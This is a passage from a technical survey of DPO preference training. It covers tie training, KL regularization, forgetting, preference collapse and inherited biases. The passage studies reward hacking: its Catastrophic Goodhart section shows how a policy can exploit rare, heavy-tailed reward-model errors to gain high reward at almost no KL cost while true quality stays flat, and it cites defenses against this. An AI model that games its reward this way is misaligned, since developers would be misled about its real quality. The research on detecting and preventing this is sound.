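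Another comment described a more realistic case, in which a quick impression correlates with true quality at 0.8 and a careful assessment at 0.95. Pairs that tie on the careful assessment will still differ in the quick impression they make, so training on these ties should reduce the model's reliance on that impression. The respondent agreed, and conceded that tie training can't make a model better than the careful judge.

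A biased judge is a harder problem than either exchange suggests. If the judge favors warmth, its ties will tend to be between a warm answer and a slightly better but less warm one. A policy with the same bias is also indifferent between the two, so by the result on selection, training on the tie would leave that bias unchanged.

*Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* argues for labeling near-equal pairs at random instead of marking the slightly better response as the winner, because spurious features are most likely to sway a judge when the real difference is tiny. The post also considers pairs in which the better response scores lower on a known spurious feature. Training on these pairs reduces the model's reliance on the feature faster than ties do, but developers have to identify the feature first. Too many such pairs would also make the model averse to the feature,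 which balanced ties can't do.

### Distance from the base model and forgetting

Tie training concerns habits a model might pick up from preference data. Whether staying close to the base model also preserves its skills is a question about forgetting, which researchers have mostly studied by comparing training methods.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (GRPO without a KL penalty). They tried dozens of settings and tested each model on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, coding and instruction following. Both methods improved the new skill, but scores on the unrelated benchmarks fell with supervised fine-tuning and barely changed with reinforcement learning.

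KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. A quadratic curve accounted for 71% of the variance in the language models and 96% in a small image classifier that the team could train to convergence. Changes in the weights or internal activations were much weaker predictors in the classifier. (The best measure averages over the base model's outputs, whereas the usual KL penalty averages over the new policy's. That version did nearly as well, at 93%.)

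The classifier had to name any digit with the same parity as the one in the picture, so for a picture of a 4, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. In reinforcement learning, all the correct digits earned the same reward, while the supervised labels came from one arbitrary distribution over them. Those labels amount to forced choices among equally good answers, and training on them moved the model further from its starting point and made it forget more than reinforcement learning did.

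Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the fully successful policy closest to the starting policy. If every policy is representable, this is the starting policy with the wrong answers removed, so the correct answers keep their original odds relative to one another, as tied responses do in the odds formula. When they chose supervised labels to minimize KL divergence, the classifier forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, which suggests that forgetting depends more on the distribution a model learns than on the algorithm.

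That is encouraging for ties, but less so for offline preference training in general. On science questions, SimPO, a preference loss with no reference policy, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. The experiment didn't include DPO.

Later work broadly supports the link between divergence from the base model and forgetting. In *GFT* (2026), supervised fine-tuning of a small mathematics model produced the largest KL divergence and clear losses on other reasoning benchmarks, while GRPO stayed close to the base model and kept most of its ability. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) is more relevant to behavior because it measured safety and helpfulness. When models were fine-tuned on school mathematics with mild to aggressive settings, rewards for both fell as the KL divergence grew, though larger models lost less. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates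 Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports negligible loss of instruction following after reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models.

The explanation is less settled. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) describes a rival account in which training on the model's own samples, rather than KL regularization, reduces forgetting. The two accounts are compatible if training on such samples keeps the divergence low, as Shenfeld and colleagues believe. But *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) argues that the KL divergence of outputs doesn't fully predict forgetting. In its comparison on science questions, reinforcement learning also preserved more of the base model's internal circuits, though it learned the new task more slowly.

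*CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) provides the strongest counter-evidence. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on one domain at a time. Average scores on other benchmarks stayed flat because gains on some offset losses of up to 67% on others, so a flat average is poor evidence that a model has kept its skills. With every existing defense they compared, the score on some benchmark fell by at least 36%. Their own method, which penalizes changes in the model's next-token predictions on inputs without meaningful content, kept the worst loss between 0.1% and 9.1%.

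Few of these experiments manipulated ambiguous feedback:

| Study | What the researchers varied | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Tied pairs, the loss and beta | KL divergence and task quality |
| Moya and colleagues, hotel task | Share and kind of ties | Accuracy after correlations change |
| Moya and colleagues, tie selection | Which ties to include | Accuracy after correlations reverse |
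| Shenfeld and colleagues | Training method and settings | KL divergence and forgetting |
| *GFT* | Training method | KL divergence and forgetting |
| *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* | Strength of later fine-tuning | Safety and helpfulness at each KL divergence |

The studies in the top three rows vary ambiguous feedback, but none of them measures forgetting across unrelated skills. The others measure the consequences of distance without varying ambiguity. Together they suggest that ties should reduce forgetting, since ties lowered KL divergence in translation and lower KL divergence goes with less forgetting, but this is plausible rather than tested. The test for implicit conservatism described earlier could settle the question if the developer also reported every old benchmark separately.

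### When the base model is already right

DPO doesn't generally preserve the reference policy, even where that policy is ideal. In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) propose that a good loss should preserve the reference policy on prompts where it matches human preferences while improving it on prompts where it is far from them. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that DPO and a wide family of related losses can't do both.

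Suppose 60% of judges prefer B to A on every prompt, and the ideal policy gives B 60% of the time. The reference policy already does this on cooking questions, but on medical questions it gives B only 10% of the time. By the odds formula, raising B to 60% on the medical questions takes a beta of about 0.16. The loss uses the same beta for every prompt, so this also raises B from 60% to 95% on the cooking questions.

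How bad this is depends on the standard. Hu and colleagues want a policy to reflect preferences proportionally, so an answer that 40% of people prefer still appears 40% of the time. Someone who wants the more popular answer every time would see 95% as an improvement. Either way, the policy has lost variety. As beta approaches zero, the optimal DPO policy gives only the most preferred response, even if people prefer it by just 51% to 49%.

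Exact ties are the exception, since they keep the reference odds at any beta. Ambiguous feedback can therefore preserve variety that a slight preference would remove. Hu and colleagues designed another loss that meets their test, and they support it with proofs and simulations. They also show that DPO's derivation no longer strictly holds once training includes early stopping or weight decay, so real runs only approximate the percentages above.

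### Rare outputs with extreme rewards

A policy can also become much worse while its KL divergence stays low. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true utility plus an error and considers the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare.

Suppose the chance that the base model produces an output with an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$. A policy can raise the frequency of such outputs to $10/t$ and behave like the base model otherwise. Its expected reward rises by about 10, whatever $t$ is. With a light-tailed error, where the chance is $e^{-t}$, the same gain costs far more:

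| Error $t$ | How often the policy exploits it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model, while its true utility stays at the base model's level. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty can raise true utility without limit.

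Kwa and colleagues tested reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the rewards looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the expected reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of about 13. So this failure probably isn't common with reward models like these. But real errors are unlikely to be independent of utility, and future rewards may have heavier tails. Kwa and colleagues conclude that KL regularization alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

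Other penalties handle rare extremes better than KL. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL divergence as a limiting case and gives more weight to large probability ratios. At order 2, it is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence. Both heavy-tailed policies in the table then have a divergence of about 4.6, so making the exploit rarer and more extreme no longer lowers the penalty. In the paper's experiments with heavy-tailed rewards and token-level attacks, higher-order penalties kept the reward closer to true quality than KL did.

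*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training toward regions where small parameter changes barely affect the objective, rather than emphasizing distance from the starting model. The theory is that the reward model is more accurate in those regions. This method outperformed a KL penalty in several kinds of reinforcement learning.

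Tied pairs offer little protection against outputs that the base model rarely produces. An output that the model produces once in a million samples will almost never appear in a comparison, so judges will rarely get to label it a tie or a loss.

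## Bad behaviors of the base model that this conservatism entrenches

Suppose a user asks for a short story about a surgeon, and the reference policy makes the surgeon a man 90% of the time and a woman 10% of the time. Judges who compare two such stories have no reason to prefer either, so they split evenly. By the odds formula, the optimal policy still writes about a woman 10% of the time. Nobody chose that figure, which probably reflects how often surgeons were women in the pretraining text and the example responses. When judges have no preference between two responses, the relative odds stay as earlier training left them, unless training on other pairs happens to shift them.

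The problem is how often the model writes each story. Judges can't see that by comparing two stories, so none of them made a mistake. Leaving the reference odds alone keeps an unfounded 90% here, whereas it kept a well-founded 70% in the calibration example.

If 60% of judges prefer the story about a woman, its probability rises to only 14% when beta is 1, but to about 86.5% when beta is 0.1. The table also covers other splits, and its last column shows a policy that writes each story as often as judges prefer it.

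| Judges who prefer the rarer story | beta = 1 | beta = 0.1 | Matching the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 55% | 12% | 45% | 55% |
| 60% | 14% | 86.5% | 60% |
| 70% | 21% | 99.8% | 70% |
| 90% | 50% | over 99.9% | 90% |

With beta at 1, 90% of the judges must prefer the rarer story for the model to write it half the time. With beta at 0.1, 55.5% is enough, and a slightly larger majority nearly eliminates the other story. A small beta therefore replaces the base model's bias with the majority's, except when the judges are exactly tied.

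### Preference collapse and the matching regularizer

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, treat the gap between the judges' preferences and the policy's as a bias of the training objective that a perfect reward model would not remove. Even with beta at 1, the policy's odds match the judges' odds only if the reference policy gives both responses equal probability.

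The bias is worst for responses that the reference policy almost never gives. If it gives a response 0.1% of the time and 90% of judges prefer that response, the optimal policy with beta at 1 gives it 0.9% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which a minority view disappears, preference collapse. They show that replacing KL with any other f-divergence, including chi-squared, still passes on the reference policy's bias. Early stopping may reduce the bias, but the training target remains biased.

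To see how often such extremes occur, they generated two responses to each prompt and calculated how the reference policy divided its probability between them. One response usually got close to 100% and the other close to 0%, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length explain much of this seemingly alarming result. If each token has a probability of 70%, a response with 50 extra tokens is about 56 million times less likely. Two stories about the same woman surgeon could differ that much. To find out whether a view has disappeared, one would have to add up the probabilities of all the responses that express it. Xiao and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that models often put over 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion. That finding bears more directly on whether views disappear, but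 a small beta could produce it too.

Their remedy is a different regularizer. They look for a function $R$ of a response's own probability such that maximizing the average of $r+R(\pi)$ gives $\pi\propto e^{r}$, which makes the policy's odds equal the judges' odds. With a multiplier $\lambda$ to make the probabilities sum to 1, the optimum satisfies

$$r+R(\pi)+\pi R'(\pi)+\lambda=0$$

At the desired policy, $r$ equals $\log\pi$ plus a constant. Substituting this and differentiating with respect to $\pi$ gives

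$$\pi R''(\pi)+2R'(\pi)+\frac{1}{\pi}=0$$

The first two terms are the second derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$, so integrating twice yields

$$R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The terms with $C_1$ and $C_2$ don't affect the optimum, because their averages are the same for every policy. That leaves the reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, and the reference policy drops out. In the surgeon example, an even split among the judges now leads to an even split between the stories.

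Matching the split in judges' preferences suits questions of taste, but if a fifth of judges prefer a false statement, the policy will make that statement a fifth of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore want matching only on prompts without a single correct answer.

Rewarding entropy also encourages a model to spread probability over all possible strings, nearly all of which are gibberish. OPT-1.3B trained this way had a perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, of about 2,344, compared with about 7 under a KL penalty. A Llama-2-7B model trained this way answered one prompt by repeating "thank" over and over.

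They therefore use the entropy term only where the reference policy's probability is at least a threshold $\alpha$, and the KL penalty elsewhere, so the reference policy again serves as a filter for natural language. Their theorem applies the threshold to whole responses, but hardly any full-length response has a probability of 10% or more. In practice, the filter presumably acts on individual tokens, which the theorem doesn't directly cover.

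Mismatch is the KL divergence between the policy's probability split over two responses and the reward model's preference between them. The table compares the KL penalty with the best threshold for each model, using a beta of 1 for Llama and 0.1 for OPT.

| Model and regularizer | Mismatch | Length | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, KL | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, matching | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
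| OPT-1.3B, KL | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, matching | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 |

The mismatch fell by about 30% for Llama and 41% for OPT. But responses more than doubled in length, and entropy fell even though the method rewards it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may concentrate the policy on responses above it.

A mismatch of 1.57 is still large. A policy that is certain of one response when the reward model is evenly split has a mismatch of only 0.69, so the trained Llama policy must have strongly favored some responses that the reward model scored lower. Because length affects these probabilities so much, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement reflects preferences.

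### Spurious weights that ties can't remove

Tied pairs have the same limitation as the KL penalty, since they shrink only the change from the reference policy's weights. In their analysis of DPO, Moya and colleagues don't assume that the reference policy ignores spurious features. They set the reference weights to zero only in a separate analysis of reward models, where shrinking the change also shrinks the weights themselves.

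Suppose the reference policy writes a warm answer four times as often as an equally helpful cool one. Training on clear pairs multiplied the odds by 55 in the earlier example, which here would raise them to about 218 to 1. Adding an equal number of balanced ties reduces the factor to 7 and the odds to about 30 to 1. More ties bring the odds closer to 4 to 1, but never below it.

In their proofs, Moya and colleagues measure deployment performance by margins relative to the reference policy. A preference for warmth that both policies share cancels out, so this measure can't detect the remaining bias.

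In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) label ties in a fixed direction instead of at random. They first train a model on documents that contain new facts, then run DPO with a prepared answer as the winner and the model's own answer as the loser. In about two thirds of the pairs, the model's answer was factually correct, so the two answers differed only in style. Ordinary DPO would lower the probability of these correct answers along with their style.

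A judge model identifies the pairs that differ only in style, and the method reverses their labels so that the model's own answer is preferred. If a share $p$ of the pairs contains a factual difference, each reversed pair gets a weight of $p/(1-p)$. For example, suppose two of five pairs contain a factual difference and the other three differ only in style. Each pair that keeps its original label pushes the model one unit toward the style of the prepared answers.

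| Treatment of the three style-only pairs | Total push on style at the start |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 5 |
| Dropped | 2 |
| Random labels, as in tie training | 2 on average |
| Reversed labels, each with weight 2/3 | 0 |

Random labels resist a change in style only after it has begun, whereas reversed labels cancel the training pressure toward that change from the first step. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair. The method also needs safeguards, such as leaving the end-of-response token out of the loss, which Yamamoto and Kawahara did because the model otherwise repeated itself endlessly.

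The new method improved accuracy on questions about the documents, but ordinary DPO with the same prepared answers did not. On AToKE, a benchmark of facts that change over time, the model reached 98.2% accuracy and could give either the old or the new fact, depending on the period in the question.

The reversed pairs in this method cancel a push away from the reference policy's own style, so the method doesn't correct that style, despite its name. If that style was the problem, the method removes a correction that would have helped.

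Yamamoto and Kawahara also point out that the KL divergence from the reference policy can't exceed the optimal policy's gain in reward over the reference, divided by beta. Otherwise the penalty would outweigh the gain, and the reference policy would score higher. They use this bound to argue that preference training leaves stored knowledge largely intact. By the same reasoning, the optimal policy keeps a faulty response if judges see no difference between it and a sound one, because replacing it would gain no reward.

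### Disagreement recorded as indifference

Suppose a user describes a symptom. Half the judges want the model to name the likely cause, and the other half want it only to recommend seeing a doctor. Within each group, 90% choose the answer their group favors. The pooled votes split evenly, so the DPO loss treats the pair as a tie. If the base model names a cause 10% of the time, it will still do so after fine-tuning.

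The first group gets the answer it wants 10% of the time and the second group 90% of the time only because the base model already favored the second answer, so the split isn't a compromise between the groups. If the model could tell the groups apart and beta were 0.1, each group would almost always get the answer it wants.

When the groups differ in size, pooling their votes makes a conflict look like a mild preference. If the first group makes up 60% of the judges, 58% of the votes favor naming a cause. With beta at 0.1, the model then names one 74% of the time for everybody.

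Disagreement is common even among trained judges. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two early projects on human feedback. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues trace disagreements to unclear tasks, different tastes in style, different views on refusals, and annotation errors. They find that most disagreements aren't just noise, and that standard reward models don't distinguish a unanimous preference from a majority view on a contested question.

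*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when the data don't record who judged or why, standard preference learning pools the judgments and ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The paper's alternative method predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. Naming a cause would get some high scores and some low ones, whereas two answers that nobody can tell apart would get similar scores from everyone. In the paper's experiments, this method detected conflicting aims in chatbot data and made the resulting model less vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safety training.

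Even after a conflict is detected, the model still needs a way to answer users whose group it doesn't know. It could ask what they want or give both kinds of answer.

### Biases that survive fine-tuning

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied more than 30 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgment like those found in people. They fine-tuned models with different random seeds and swapped the instruction datasets between them. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared only their fine-tuning data. This is good evidence that biases from pretraining can persist through fine-tuning, but ambiguous preferences can't explain the result because the experiment used instruction data.

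Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, also found that a model's earlier behavior can persist after preference training. They ran DPO on two 7-billion-parameter models with UltraFeedback data and checked how often each policy gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. The table also shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

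| Beta | Mistral: winner more likely | Mistral: win rate | Tulu 2: winner more likely | Tulu 2: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 43.5% | 7.6% | 43.9% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 49.5% | 14.0% | 46.2% | 9.4% |
| 0.05 | 51.3% | 13.3% | 48.3% | 10.0% |
| 0.02 | 54.4% | 16.1% | 53.6% | 10.5% |
| 0.01 | 60.5% | 16.3% | 60.5% | 7.9% |
| 0.005 | 70.4% | 12.4% | 68.0% | degenerate output |

With beta at 0.1, the Mistral model's margin favored the response the judges preferred in 71.8% of pairs, but the policy gave that response the higher probability in only 49.5%. DPO had learned much of what the judges preferred without overturning the reference policy's ranking. Differences in length probably explain part of that ranking, so not every pair left in the wrong order reflects a harmful habit.

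None of these studies isolates ambiguous feedback as the cause. Itzhak and colleagues varied pretraining and instruction data, and Liu and colleagues varied beta. The experiments that did vary ties measured distance from the reference policy or newly learned biases, but not inherited ones. A direct test would start with two copies of a reference policy with a known bias, such as the one about surgeons. Developers would train both on the same clear pairs, add ties between the two kinds of story for only one copy, and count how often each resulting policy wrote about a woman on new prompts. If the bias persisted equally in both, the ties wouldn't be the cause.

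### Changing beta or the reference policy

Reducing beta is the easiest remedy, and experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that the usual value of 0.1 is often too high. The best win rates came at 0.01 for Mistral and 0.02 for Tulu 2. But halving those values hurt both models, and at 0.005 Tulu 2 broke down. Liu and colleagues found that a smaller beta greatly changed the probabilities of more tokens, which they think makes the model unstable.

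Another option is to periodically replace the reference policy with the trained one. Liu and colleagues cite work by Gorbatovski and colleagues in which this improved DPO. If each round reaches its optimum and the rewards stay the same, ten rounds with beta at 1 produce the same policy as one round with beta at 0.1. Updating therefore gradually weakens the penalty, and small majorities again come to dominate. When preferences are exactly tied, each new reference policy has the same odds as the last, so the surgeon is still a woman 10% of the time after any number of updates.

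Choosing a different reference policy can change the effect of a tie. Suppose the model being trained writes about a woman surgeon 10% of the time, and developers use as the reference another model that does so 40% of the time. With beta at 0.1, the margin of the story about a woman starts at −0.18 instead of zero. A balanced tie pulls that margin toward zero, which raises the story's probability toward 40%. Ties then move the model toward the reference model's defaults, including any bad ones, so developers would have to check those defaults first.

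Liu and colleagues tried two reference models that were more capable than the model being trained. A stronger reference improved DPO only when it was compatible with the model being trained, which they think depends on similarities such as architecture or pretraining data. The reference and the trained model didn't need to share a tokenizer. These tests measured instruction following, so they don't show whether a better reference policy removes social or cognitive biases.

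Developers can also drop the reference policy. Liu and colleagues prove that DPO without it is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. With beta at 1, this is the matching objective of Xiao and colleagues. But in Liu and colleagues' experiments, DPO without a reference policy did no better than ordinary DPO with a well-chosen beta. Dropping the reference policy also removes protection for good behaviors that the preference data don't cover.

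### Collecting better feedback

If developers know about a fault, they can collect comparisons that target it. To bring the odds of a warm answer from 4 to 1 down to even, DPO needs a margin of about −0.14 when beta is 0.1, which means the cool answer must win about 53.5% of the comparisons. If it wins 60%, the odds become 14 to 1 in its favor, so a modest correction can overshoot. About 800 votes are also needed to place 53.5% two standard errors above an even split. With beta at 1, the cool answer would have to win 80% of the time, which makes overshooting less likely but requires much more lopsided labels.

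More informative options for judges, such as the "both bad" vote that Chatbot Arena already offers, may help with faults that developers don't know about. If such a vote counts as a tie, DPO trains the model to keep the two bad answers at the same relative odds as in the reference model. DPO has no direct way to use the information that both answers are bad, since lowering both probabilities by the same factor leaves the margin unchanged.

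A loss that scores responses one at a time could use these votes. KTO (Ethayarajh et al., 2024), for example, learns from labels that mark single responses as desirable or undesirable. But lowering the probability of two bad answers can raise the probability of a response that nobody judged, as in the egg example with three answers. It is safer to have someone write a good answer and add pairs in which it is preferred to both bad ones.

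"Cannot tell" should also be a separate label from a tie. A judge who can't check two proofs hasn't shown that they are equally good, but a balanced tie would hold the model to its reference odds as if the judge had. Developers could send these pairs to an expert or leave them out. If they leave out every pair that judges find too hard, the model gets no correction on difficult questions, where users are also least likely to notice its mistakes.
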